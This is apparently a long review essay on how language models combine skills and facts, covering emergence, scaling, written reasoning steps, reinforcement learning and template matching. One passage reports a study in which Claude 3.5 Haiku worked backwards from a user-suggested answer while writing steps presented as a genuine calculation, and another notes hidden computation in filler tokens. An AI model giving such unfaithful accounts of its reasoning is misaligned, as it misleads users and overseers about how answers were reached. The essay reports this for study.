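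When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama only on texts that each illustrated a single skill, its score on individual literary and rhetorical skills rose from 52% to 87%, but it got no better at combining two skills. Mistral gained more from this training, so part of its improvement may have come from illustrating each skill more clearly. Texts with three skills were especially useful. Llama got full marks on 11% of four-skill combinations after training on 8,000 texts that included three-skill texts, but on only about 1% after training on some 10,000 texts with one or two skills.

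GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, so the models might only have learned to write texts that GPT-4 scores highly. To check this, Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus regrade Llama's texts. Claude gave higher scores but found the same pattern, with four-skill scores rising from 8% to 26%. The gains are therefore unlikely to reflect only GPT-4's preferences, though a model could still have learned from GPT-4 how to write for this particular test. Zhao and colleagues describe what the models learned as a "meta-skill", but acknowledge that all the skills are closely related. On the hardest version of the test, with five held-out skills and the common ones removed, both models scored 5% or below even after training on four-skill texts.

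### Sudden and gradual improvement

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples include multi-step reasoning. Gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden jump on the whole task, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. A jump therefore doesn't have to mean that the model suddenly started to understand something.

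Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. It succeeds 0.1% of the time when p is 50%, 11% when p is 80%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%. A researcher who tests a few sizes of model and scores only the final answer sees the success rate stay near zero and then rise steeply, even if accuracy on each step has improved steadily.

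In Skill-Mix, for example, most of the apparent leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on combinations of four skills comes from requiring everything to be right at once. GPT-3.5 got full marks on 8% of combinations and GPT-4 on 52%. By a measure that gives partial credit for each skill, they scored 54% and 88%. Raising these scores to the fourth power gives about 9% and 60%, close to the scores for full marks.

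In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found a similar rise during training. They trained image generators on simple shapes that varied in form, colour and size, and left out some combinations. The ability to draw the missing combinations appeared suddenly, after the model had made progress on each property separately. They scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its form, colour and size were right, so the multiplicative pattern comes partly from their measure. The same is true of any test that counts an image as wrong when one property is wrong.

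In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities come from the choice of measure. As *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the GPT-3 family's arithmetic seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers counted exactly correct answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens. The survey objects that the second measure can reward useless answers. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 may have only one wrong token although it is off by 7,000.

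A smooth measure doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct option on two multiple-choice exams. This probability can rise gradually, but it began to rise only once the models' prediction error had fallen below a certain level. That is evidence of a real threshold in performance on those exams. Multiplication could still explain the threshold, because a model may need several abilities to raise the probability of the correct option, and that probability would then behave like a product too.

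Some of the evidence for sudden change comes from measurements taken during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the variety of words a small model produced, shifted abruptly at the same time. In Wang and colleagues' grokking experiments, however, the second half of the circuit formed slowly while the score on new combinations was still low. Change could be sudden in some models or abilities and gradual in others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually.

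A jump in the score on whole tasks matters in practice, because a ten-step procedure is useful if it works 90% of the time but not if it works 35% of the time. But the jump alone doesn't show that the model has begun to solve the task in a new way.

### More data or more varied data

Arora and Goyal's theory treats scale as the cause of composition, but experiments suggest that composition depends on what the additional data contains. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain neural networks without attention on artificial tasks. Each task mixed a few modules from a larger set, for example up to 3 of 16, and they held some mixtures out of training. Larger networks did better on the held-out mixtures, as did networks trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible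 tasks.

It is perhaps surprising that scale helps with new combinations, because a larger network also has more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can handle every mixture of modules with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The number of mixtures to memorize, however, grows exponentially with the number of modules in each mixture. In large task families, combining modules therefore takes far fewer neurons than memorizing every mixture. The proof shows that a network can do this, but not that training will produce one that does.

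Training had to cover the modules well. The networks did worse when some modules appeared only in isolation from the rest, and noticeably worse on mixtures with modules that were rare in training. Having a few very common modules did no harm, so the problem was too little exposure to some modules rather than imbalance itself.

Two studies of images support the point about coverage. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations in basic settings. More data of the same kind was not enough to prevent this, but more varied data helped, even when the amount of data was fixed. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' claim on visual puzzles and found no noticeable gain between 1 million and 25 million parameters. These models are small by current standards, but the result shows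 that larger models do not automatically do better.

### Why rare facts are different

Training text combines skills far more often than it combines unrelated facts. By Yu and colleagues' estimates, an average pair of skills from their list should occur together about 10 million times in RedPajama. If two unrelated facts were each stated in 1,000 sentences, scattered independently among 50 billion, we would expect them to share a sentence 0.00002 times. So a model that writes a text with six skills is extending smaller combinations that were very common in its training text, while a model asked to join two obscure facts may be joining them for the first time.

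The random links in Arora and Goyal's theory are also less plausible for facts. Metaphor appears alongside almost any other skill, but a minor politician's birth year appears mainly in biographies of that politician. When some skills are more common than others, the theorem weights each skill by how often it occurs and guarantees competence on skills that make up most of the total weight. Rare facts carry so little weight that a model could fail on nearly all of them and the guarantee would still hold. Arora and Goyal expect models to learn combinations of frequent skills first.

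Experiments on frequency support the same conclusion, although none tested stored facts. Redhardt and colleagues' networks performed poorly on rare modules, and Okawa and colleagues' image generators needed considerably more training to combine rare properties. When Yu and colleagues removed the common skills, GPT-4's score on combining five skills fell from 24% to 12%, though the comparison is rough because so few combinations were left.

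The tasks also differ. The Skill-Mix prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model can use a new forward pass for every word, then revise its draft. A model that answers a two-hop question immediately has only one pass. A larger model may therefore be much better at fitting a metaphor and a syllogism into one sentence but still fail to say when Barack's wife was born.

Scale could still help models combine facts. With more training text, more facts appear as second hops. If combining facts depends on that exposure, larger models should learn to combine well-known facts first and obscure ones later or never. That would fit both the compositionality gap that persisted as GPT-3 grew and the newest models' gains on two-hop questions.

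## What do written steps and reinforcement learning add?

Written steps let a language model combine facts that it can't combine in a single forward pass, because each step it writes becomes input for the next pass. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers, makes models much better at writing useful steps. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In experiments, the outcome depends a lot on whether the training problems require the model to combine skills.

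### Writing down the bridge entity

When a model has to complete "Barack's wife was born in" in a single forward pass, it may identify Michelle only after the layers that store her birth year have already run.

If the model writes its steps, it has to recall only one fact in each pass through the network. It first outputs the name of Barack's wife, "Michelle", and the system adds that token to the text and runs the network again. "Michelle" now enters at the bottom layer, as it did when the model trained on the sentence "Michelle was born in 1964". The lower layers can therefore look up the year where training first stored it.

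A looped transformer gets a similar benefit by sending its internal state through the same layers again. Writing out a step passes on less information, because only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer. If the model gives "Michelle" a probability of 60% and another name 40%, it has to write one name, and the next step builds on that name.

Written steps can't supply a fact the model can't recall. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son will get stuck at a step that requires the son's name. It could list actors and recall each one's mother, since it learned the fact in that direction, but this works only if Cruise is on the list. The model also has to know which steps to write, and a hard mathematics problem doesn't spell them out as the Barack question more or less does.

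### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it outputs a token. When it writes out steps, it uses the same layers again for each token, so the length of the calculation no longer depends on the number of layers.

Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved a general version of this in 2024. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take one or two bits and output one. If a circuit of T gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing T tokens, one for each gate. At each step, attention fetches the next gate's inputs, the feed-forward part computes its output, and the model writes that output down for later steps to use. The network does have to be wider for longer inputs, but the width grows only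 slowly with input length.

Without written steps, a transformer of this kind (with numbers of fixed precision) can't determine whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Writing steps lets it record whether the count so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes "odd, odd, even, odd", and each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current digit.

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Pretraining data includes many worked solutions that a model can imitate, and developers now add a further training stage that rewards the model for solutions that work.

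### Rewarding the answer

In reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at the same problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs tests if the answer is code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce a solution that somebody else has written.

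Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt i earns a reward of rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

With two successes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

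The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before RL can reinforce anything. This is why some researchers doubt that RL can create an ability.

### Better odds or new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL lets models solve problems that they previously could not. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.98¹²⁸).

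Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. As RL continued, accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the range of problems the model could solve at all tended to shrink.

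A model can get a mathematics answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the written solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had written at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. On this evidence, RL had made the models more likely to use methods they already had. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model often extended the range of problems a model could solve.

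Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found something similar on standard tests of composition. In one test, the model must produce the actions that carry out a command such as "jump twice and turn left", and the sequences are longer than those in training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 18% after further RL with a right-or-wrong reward. RL helped mainly on the first attempt, and the supervised model did about as well when both models had many attempts.

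These results are good evidence about the training runs studied. But pass@k gives full credit for a solution that appears once in 128 attempts, even if the model can't distinguish it from the other 127. Most people would hesitate to say that a student who worked this way knew how to solve the problem. Yue and colleagues also used models trained on fairly small public sets of problems, and they say that longer training or more interaction with an environment might have a larger effect.

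### Learning to combine invented functions

RL does seem to add an ability in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of invented functions that change one string of letters into another. As a simple illustration, suppose f reverses a string and g doubles each letter. Then f turns "cat" into "tac", and g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". The model learned the individual functions first. RL then rewarded only the final string, so the model had to work out any intermediate strings itself.

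What the model learned depended on the problems used for RL. Training on single functions made it very good at those, but it could not combine them. When the problems applied two functions in sequence, the model learned to handle new pairs of functions and also chains of more than two, which had not appeared in its RL training. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

The ability also carried over to a different task, for which the model had learned only the individual skills. This suggests that it had learned something general about combining steps, as well as something about these strings.

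In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the conclusion drawn from pass@k holds only for tasks the base model already does fairly well on when given enough attempts. If the base model can solve nearly every problem in 256 attempts, an RL-trained model has little room to show a new ability. On their composed functions, the RL-trained model kept an advantage at larger k.

### Separate skills first

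*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to the Barack question, in which the model had to combine facts from its weights with new facts from the prompt. For example, a question might ask what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to supply other facts from memory.

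They invented the biographies, so no model could have read them in pretraining, and used 39 kinds of relation, such as "spouse" and "business partner". The model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, wrote out its steps, and each question required two to five hops. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning to answer questions from memory and questions from the prompt, but never to combine the two sources. Another trained directly on the combined questions. Before any RL, they scored as follows on combined questions:

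| Supervised training | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | At least one relation absent from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The combined task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained on the combined task had apparently learned particular sequences of relations, and did badly when a question included a relation it hadn't practised. The figure is 18% in the main results but 8% in an appendix, which would make the drop even larger. The other model had both skills but often failed to combine them.

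Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned the skills separately. It hardly helped models that had trained on a small number of combined questions, even though they started with similar scores. Models that had learned only one of the two skills also ended with much lower accuracy than the one that had learned both.

Cheng and colleagues then applied the pass@k test. When the model had first been trained on the two skills separately, RL produced a lead that remained at 512 attempts. When it had first received supervised training on the combined task, the lead had almost disappeared by 32 attempts. They conclude that RL can create an ability or amplify an existing one, depending on what the model has learned first.

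The written steps also showed where the model made mistakes. Before RL, it usually went wrong early, while using facts from the prompt. On questions it still got wrong after RL, the first mistake came on average 72% of the way through the chain, and 70% of these mistakes involved facts from memory. RL had taught it to connect the two sources, but it couldn't always recall the facts it needed.

### Practice in combining

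He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked which kind of practice transfers. This Stanford group (a different He from the author of the "fake grokking" work) trained models to update data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a program. In a single-skill problem, the model might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed problem, it might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

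One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained by RL on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Both were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems of length up to 30. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both. Two other model families showed the same pattern when insertions and deletions alternated.

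The difference was largest on a task where the model had to work out several branches separately and then merge the results. All versions were almost perfect at the single operations. On the composed task, the score of the model that had practised only single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The model that had practised the whole task did much better, though its score also fell sharply.

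He et al. prove an inequality that helps explain this. If ε is the model's error rate on the single operations it practised, its chance of failing a composed task is at most Cε, where C measures how often the task leads to situations that were rare in that practice. C is at least the number of steps, so for a 30-step task and a 1% error rate, this upper limit on the failure rate is at best 30%, and it is higher if the task keeps producing unfamiliar situations. Conversely, a model that reliably completes whole sequences must get the first operation right, so its error rate on similar single operations must be low.

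*OMEGA* (2025) found the same problem in mathematics. After RL on two separate skills, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but almost always failed on problems that needed both.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. Yuan's model learned to combine functions only when its RL problems required it, and Cheng's model also received its RL on combined questions. In both cases, knowing the separate skills was not enough. Those skills do seem necessary, in the sense that a model can't combine operations it can't perform, but the model may not need a separate stage of training for each one. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that models given RL on composed string problems became as accurate on the single functions as models trained directly on those functions.

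It is less clear whether RL can start this practice without worked examples of combination. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave a model chains of small algebra problems in which each part needed the result of the one before. RL improved the model's performance on chains of three to five parts only if supervised training had already included chains of two. Without those, the model made no progress, although it could solve the individual parts. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan's result.

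One possible explanation is the initial success rate. Cheng's model already answered 24 to 35% of the combined questions before RL, so most groups of eight attempts would have contained a correct answer to reward. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain a correct answer. A few worked examples could raise the rate enough for RL to improve it further. None of these studies varied the initial rate while holding everything else fixed, so this remains a guess.

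### Joining ordinary mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made practice problems of this kind out of existing ones. They had noticed that RL was running out of useful problems, because Qwen3-4B no longer learned anything from those it solved on every attempt. Within 50 training steps, these made up over half of the problems, and the share later levelled off at around 75%.

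Their method makes the second problem depend on the answer to the first. In one example, X is the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The solutions are 2 and 5, so X is 7. Y is 6 less than X, and it replaces the number 1 in a second problem about simplifying an algebraic expression. The model can't solve the second problem without first finding X, and it gets a reward only for the final answer.

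After RL on problems joined in pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on problems joined in threes, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 73.7% and 46.4%. These differences compare two kinds of RL training, so they don't measure the total gain from RL. Training on joined problems also improved scores on ordinary ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.5% after RL on joined pairs and 23.3% after RL on ordinary problems.

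Part of that gain came from having more problems, because the joined set was much larger than the original. But two other comparisons, with training sets of the same size, show that the dependency matters. When Xu and colleagues put two unrelated problems side by side, the model averaged 24.8% across six benchmarks, below the 28.1% it got from ordinary RL. When the second problem depended on the first, the average was 30.3%. It fell back to 28.0% when they supplied the intermediate value, so the model benefited from having to find that value and use it.

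### Which combinations stay hard

The number of steps in a combination doesn't reliably predict how hard it is. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) showed this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can use 2, 2, 3 and 4 to reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. To test new combinations without making the puzzles longer, the researchers also removed from training every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with the four-number extensions of that form. The model still learned to use those forms.

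Some shapes remained much less reliable than others. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct when the model used each shape, for four-number expressions whose last operation is division:

| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | (A × B − C) / D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
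| One on the left, three on the right | A / (B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

An expression of the last shape can reach 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3, since 8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24. The model has to write "8 / (" before it writes the complicated part that makes this a good start. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. A model working from left to right must commit to a plan before carrying out the part the plan depends on. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of difficulty, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the pattern. The effect seems to weaken in larger models. When subtraction was the last operation, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on the right-heavy shape than on the left-heavy one.

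They found a similar preference in a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. In its supervised training data, 35% of the relevant proofs had the harder part second. After RL, 29% of the proofs the model wrote for the same problems did. This comparison is rough because the training data is only a substitute for the model's behaviour before RL.

Countdown also shows why it is hard to tell whether RL creates an ability or amplifies one. Before RL, the model could write expressions like A/B + C, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them. One could say that RL amplified the use of existing expressions, or that it created the ability to recognise when they were useful.

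The distinction is even less clear for long chains. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 20% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in ten million attempts, too rarely for any pass@k test to detect. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model completes the chain 35% of the time. The model could sometimes do every step before RL, but in practice it would never have produced the full solution. Similarly, Cheng's model kept its lead at 512 attempts, which shows that the base model rarely found those solutions, but not that it never could. I think the more useful finding for composition is that RL can make rare combinations dependable, including some longer than those in its training.

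### Checking and retrying

A chain of steps is fragile if one mistake ruins everything after it. At a 2% error rate per step, a model completes 30 steps without a mistake only about 55% of the time. If it detects and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and it succeeds about 94% of the time. The number of steps it can reliably complete then depends mainly on the mistakes it fails to detect.

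Written steps let a model correct its mistakes because it can reread an earlier line and replace it, whereas a single forward pass leaves no comparable record to return to. RL can encourage this behaviour without examples of it, since an attempt that contains a mistake and a correction receives the same reward as one that was right throughout. RL probably doesn't create the behaviour, since Yue and colleagues found long solutions with signs of reflection among the base model's attempts at very hard problems, though they had to pick these from 2,048 samples.

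Starting again can also help if the model can recognise a good answer. A method that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. In Countdown, the model can check an expression by calculating its value, and a programmer can provide tests to check code. Recalled facts are harder to check. If a model wrongly remembers that Michelle was born in 1962, it may recall the same year each time it checks, and the agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

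### Do the steps show how the model reached its answer?

Written steps are often part of the computation, but they can also be a justification for an answer the model reached another way. They were clearly part of the computation in Balesni and colleagues' models, which needed written steps to give the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Writing the spouse's name, "Hay", must have contributed to the answer.

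Results on joined mathematics problems suggest the same thing. Xu and colleagues found that the model reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value in only 0.43% of all the attempts they analysed. The final answer seems to have depended on the intermediate value almost every time, although this doesn't show that all the other sentences in the solution mattered.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate 5 × cos(23423) and round it down, and told it that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The cosine is about 0.76, so the right answer is 3. The researchers traced the 0.8 inside the model back to the suggested answer. Claude had worked backwards from 4 to find a number that would produce it, but wrote its solution as if it had calculated the cosine.

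Even written steps that look accurate may omit part of the model's computation. Gemini 3 Pro got more two-hop questions right when Greenblatt added a meaningless list of numbers to the prompt, so a model can use extra tokens to compute without describing what it computes. A model that can join two facts in one forward pass may also compute the answer before it writes the first step.

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step. Suppose a model writes "Barack's wife is Michelle", and we replace "Michelle" with "Hillary" before letting it continue. If it answers 1947, Hillary Clinton's birth year, the written name determined the answer. If it still answers 1964, the model either corrected the false step or had another way to get the year. This test is most informative for problems that the model can't solve without writing, because there it has the fewest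 other ways to reach the answer.

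## Are the reasoning patterns general procedures or matched templates?

Language models seem to use both general procedures and matched templates, along with methods that fit neither description. They can apply a method to numbers that probably never appeared together in their training data, but they also apply familiar solutions to problems that only look familiar. How often they make this mistake varies a lot between models, and it may depend on whether a model writes out its steps.

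### What would tell them apart

A procedure is a method that works on any suitable input. For example, someone who knows to divide the difference in height by the horizontal distance can find the slope of a line through any two points. A template is a remembered problem together with its solution. It works on problems that closely resemble the original, but fails when a problem looks similar but needs a different method.

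Researchers test whether a model is following a general procedure or matching a template by changing something that shouldn't matter. They can rename the people in a word problem, change the numbers, add an irrelevant detail, or ask for the same steps more times. A model following a general procedure should still solve the problem after any of these changes, while one matching a template should fail after some of them.

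Failure on long problems is the hardest of these to interpret, because a model that follows the right procedure but occasionally slips will also fail on them. Mistakes are stronger evidence of template matching if they depend on what the training data contained, or if they come sooner in longer problems than in shorter ones.

### Fragments of a multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for templates. It represents each problem as a computation graph, in which every intermediate value is a point and arrows show which values it depends on. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to get 343. Longer numbers give deeper and wider graphs.

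GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training included the full written working.

To find out why, they took each value in the model's working and checked whether the whole part of the graph leading to it had appeared in training. These fragments had appeared significantly more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the model was matching fragments of graphs and had not learned to multiply. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and fragments that recur often may also be easier, for example because they contain zeros or need no carrying.

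Two other results are harder to explain if the model was following the school method. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a combination of sizes it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. It must have had another way to reach those answers. The models also learned patterns that give part of an answer without the full calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on the first digits. Dziri and colleagues predicted which patterns a model would pick up from the share of uncertainty about an output digit Y that knowing some input digits X removes:

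(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so knowing them leaves no uncertainty about it.

They also argued that long calculations must fail. If a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and returns from a wrong value to the right one with probability at most c, its success rate on a very long calculation can't exceed

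c / (c + ε).

With an error rate of 2% and a 0.1% chance of recovery, the ceiling on accuracy is about 5%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery is rare because a wrong number seldom leads to the right answer by luck. But the chance of recovery is much higher for a model that corrects its written steps. If that chance is 90%, the ceiling is about 98%, which barely limits a model that checks its work well.

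Too little training may also partly explain the failure to generalize. The longest run without written intermediate steps made 60 passes through the data, cost $50,000, and showed no sign of grokking, but Wang and colleagues' small model needed far more passes on a simpler task. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that their budget kept them from training longer.

These results describe GPT-3 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023, and the transformer design doesn't make them permanent. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma's theorem on written steps also covers long multiplication. A model with a code interpreter can also get the right product by running a program, but that shows only that it chose the right operation.

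### Neither a table nor the school method

A model may do arithmetic without using the methods taught in school or memorizing the answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models, including Llama 3 8B, complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single forward pass.

Researchers used patching to find the parts of Llama that carry out the calculation, and these parts accounted for 96% of its performance. The model builds the answer in the feed-forward parts of its middle and later layers. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (single feed-forward units), or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to get most sums right.

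Most of these neurons follow a simple rule about the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. In a simplified example, one rule might favour results from 150 to 180, another results that end in 8, and a third results just below 160. Only the correct answer, 158, satisfies all three.

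Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automated method matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule that a person can describe. To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons matched to one rule. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. It fell much further when they switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular sum. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

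A few thousand neurons handle the roughly half a million additions of whole numbers with a result of 1,000 or less, using rules that each cover many sums, so the model isn't looking up answers in a table. It also doesn't use the school method of working through the columns and carrying. The rules work well on new pairs of numbers, which is one test of a procedure. But we would expect them to fail the test of length, because a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to ten-digit numbers. The model also makes mistakes within the range the rules cover, apparently because they sometimes give the right answer too little total support.

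The result applies to models that treat a number such as 226 as one token and do sums without written steps. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads digits separately might work differently. They also defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on what the neurons do.

### Documents that show how

Researchers can also test this by examining which training documents a model's answers depend on. If the model solves problems by recalling similar ones, these should be documents that contain the answers, whereas if it has learned a procedure, they should be documents that show the procedure. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion.

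The direct test would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer becomes less probable. This is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect of giving a document slightly more weight:

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L.

∇L measures how the document's prediction error changes as each parameter changes, and ∇f does the same for the log-probability of the answer. H measures how the total training error curves around the current parameters, which determines how far a little more training on one document would move them. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

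For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope between two points, and the models wrote out their steps.

The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of at least one step in lower-ranked documents, so the answers weren't simply missing from the data.

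The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some with the formula or with code for it, such as a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1. A document that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever the numbers. This overlap was mostly absent for factual questions and for questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Similar wording therefore can't be the whole reason for the overlap, though Ruis and colleagues think the layout of the steps accounts for some of it.

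Ruis and colleagues sampled 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. The models may rely on rare documents that the sample missed, in which case the highest-ranked documents were only the most influential of those sampled. The researchers think this unlikely for such simple mathematics, but can't rule it out. The estimate is also approximate, because it covers only the feed-forward parameters, treats the layers as independent and leaves out the later training on instructions.

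This is good evidence against recall of whole answers, but not against templates in general. The formula (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) is a template with four blanks, and finding a slope only requires filling them in correctly. Whether the model has learned a general procedure depends on how many kinds of input it can put in the blanks and whether it can tell when the formula applies.

The findings on arithmetic are also compatible with the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. A model could learn from worked examples to do the brackets first, write "7 − 4 = 3" and then multiply, while using a bag of heuristics to get the 3 and the 21.

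### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested how names, numbers and irrelevant details affect models' answers. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with blanks. They filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, which they gave to 25 models with worked examples in the prompt.

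Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores across versions differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but I don't think the spread shows much. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than they did on average on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. The models had probably been trained on some of the original questions and retained something about them. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, so not every model of the time depended on the original numbers.

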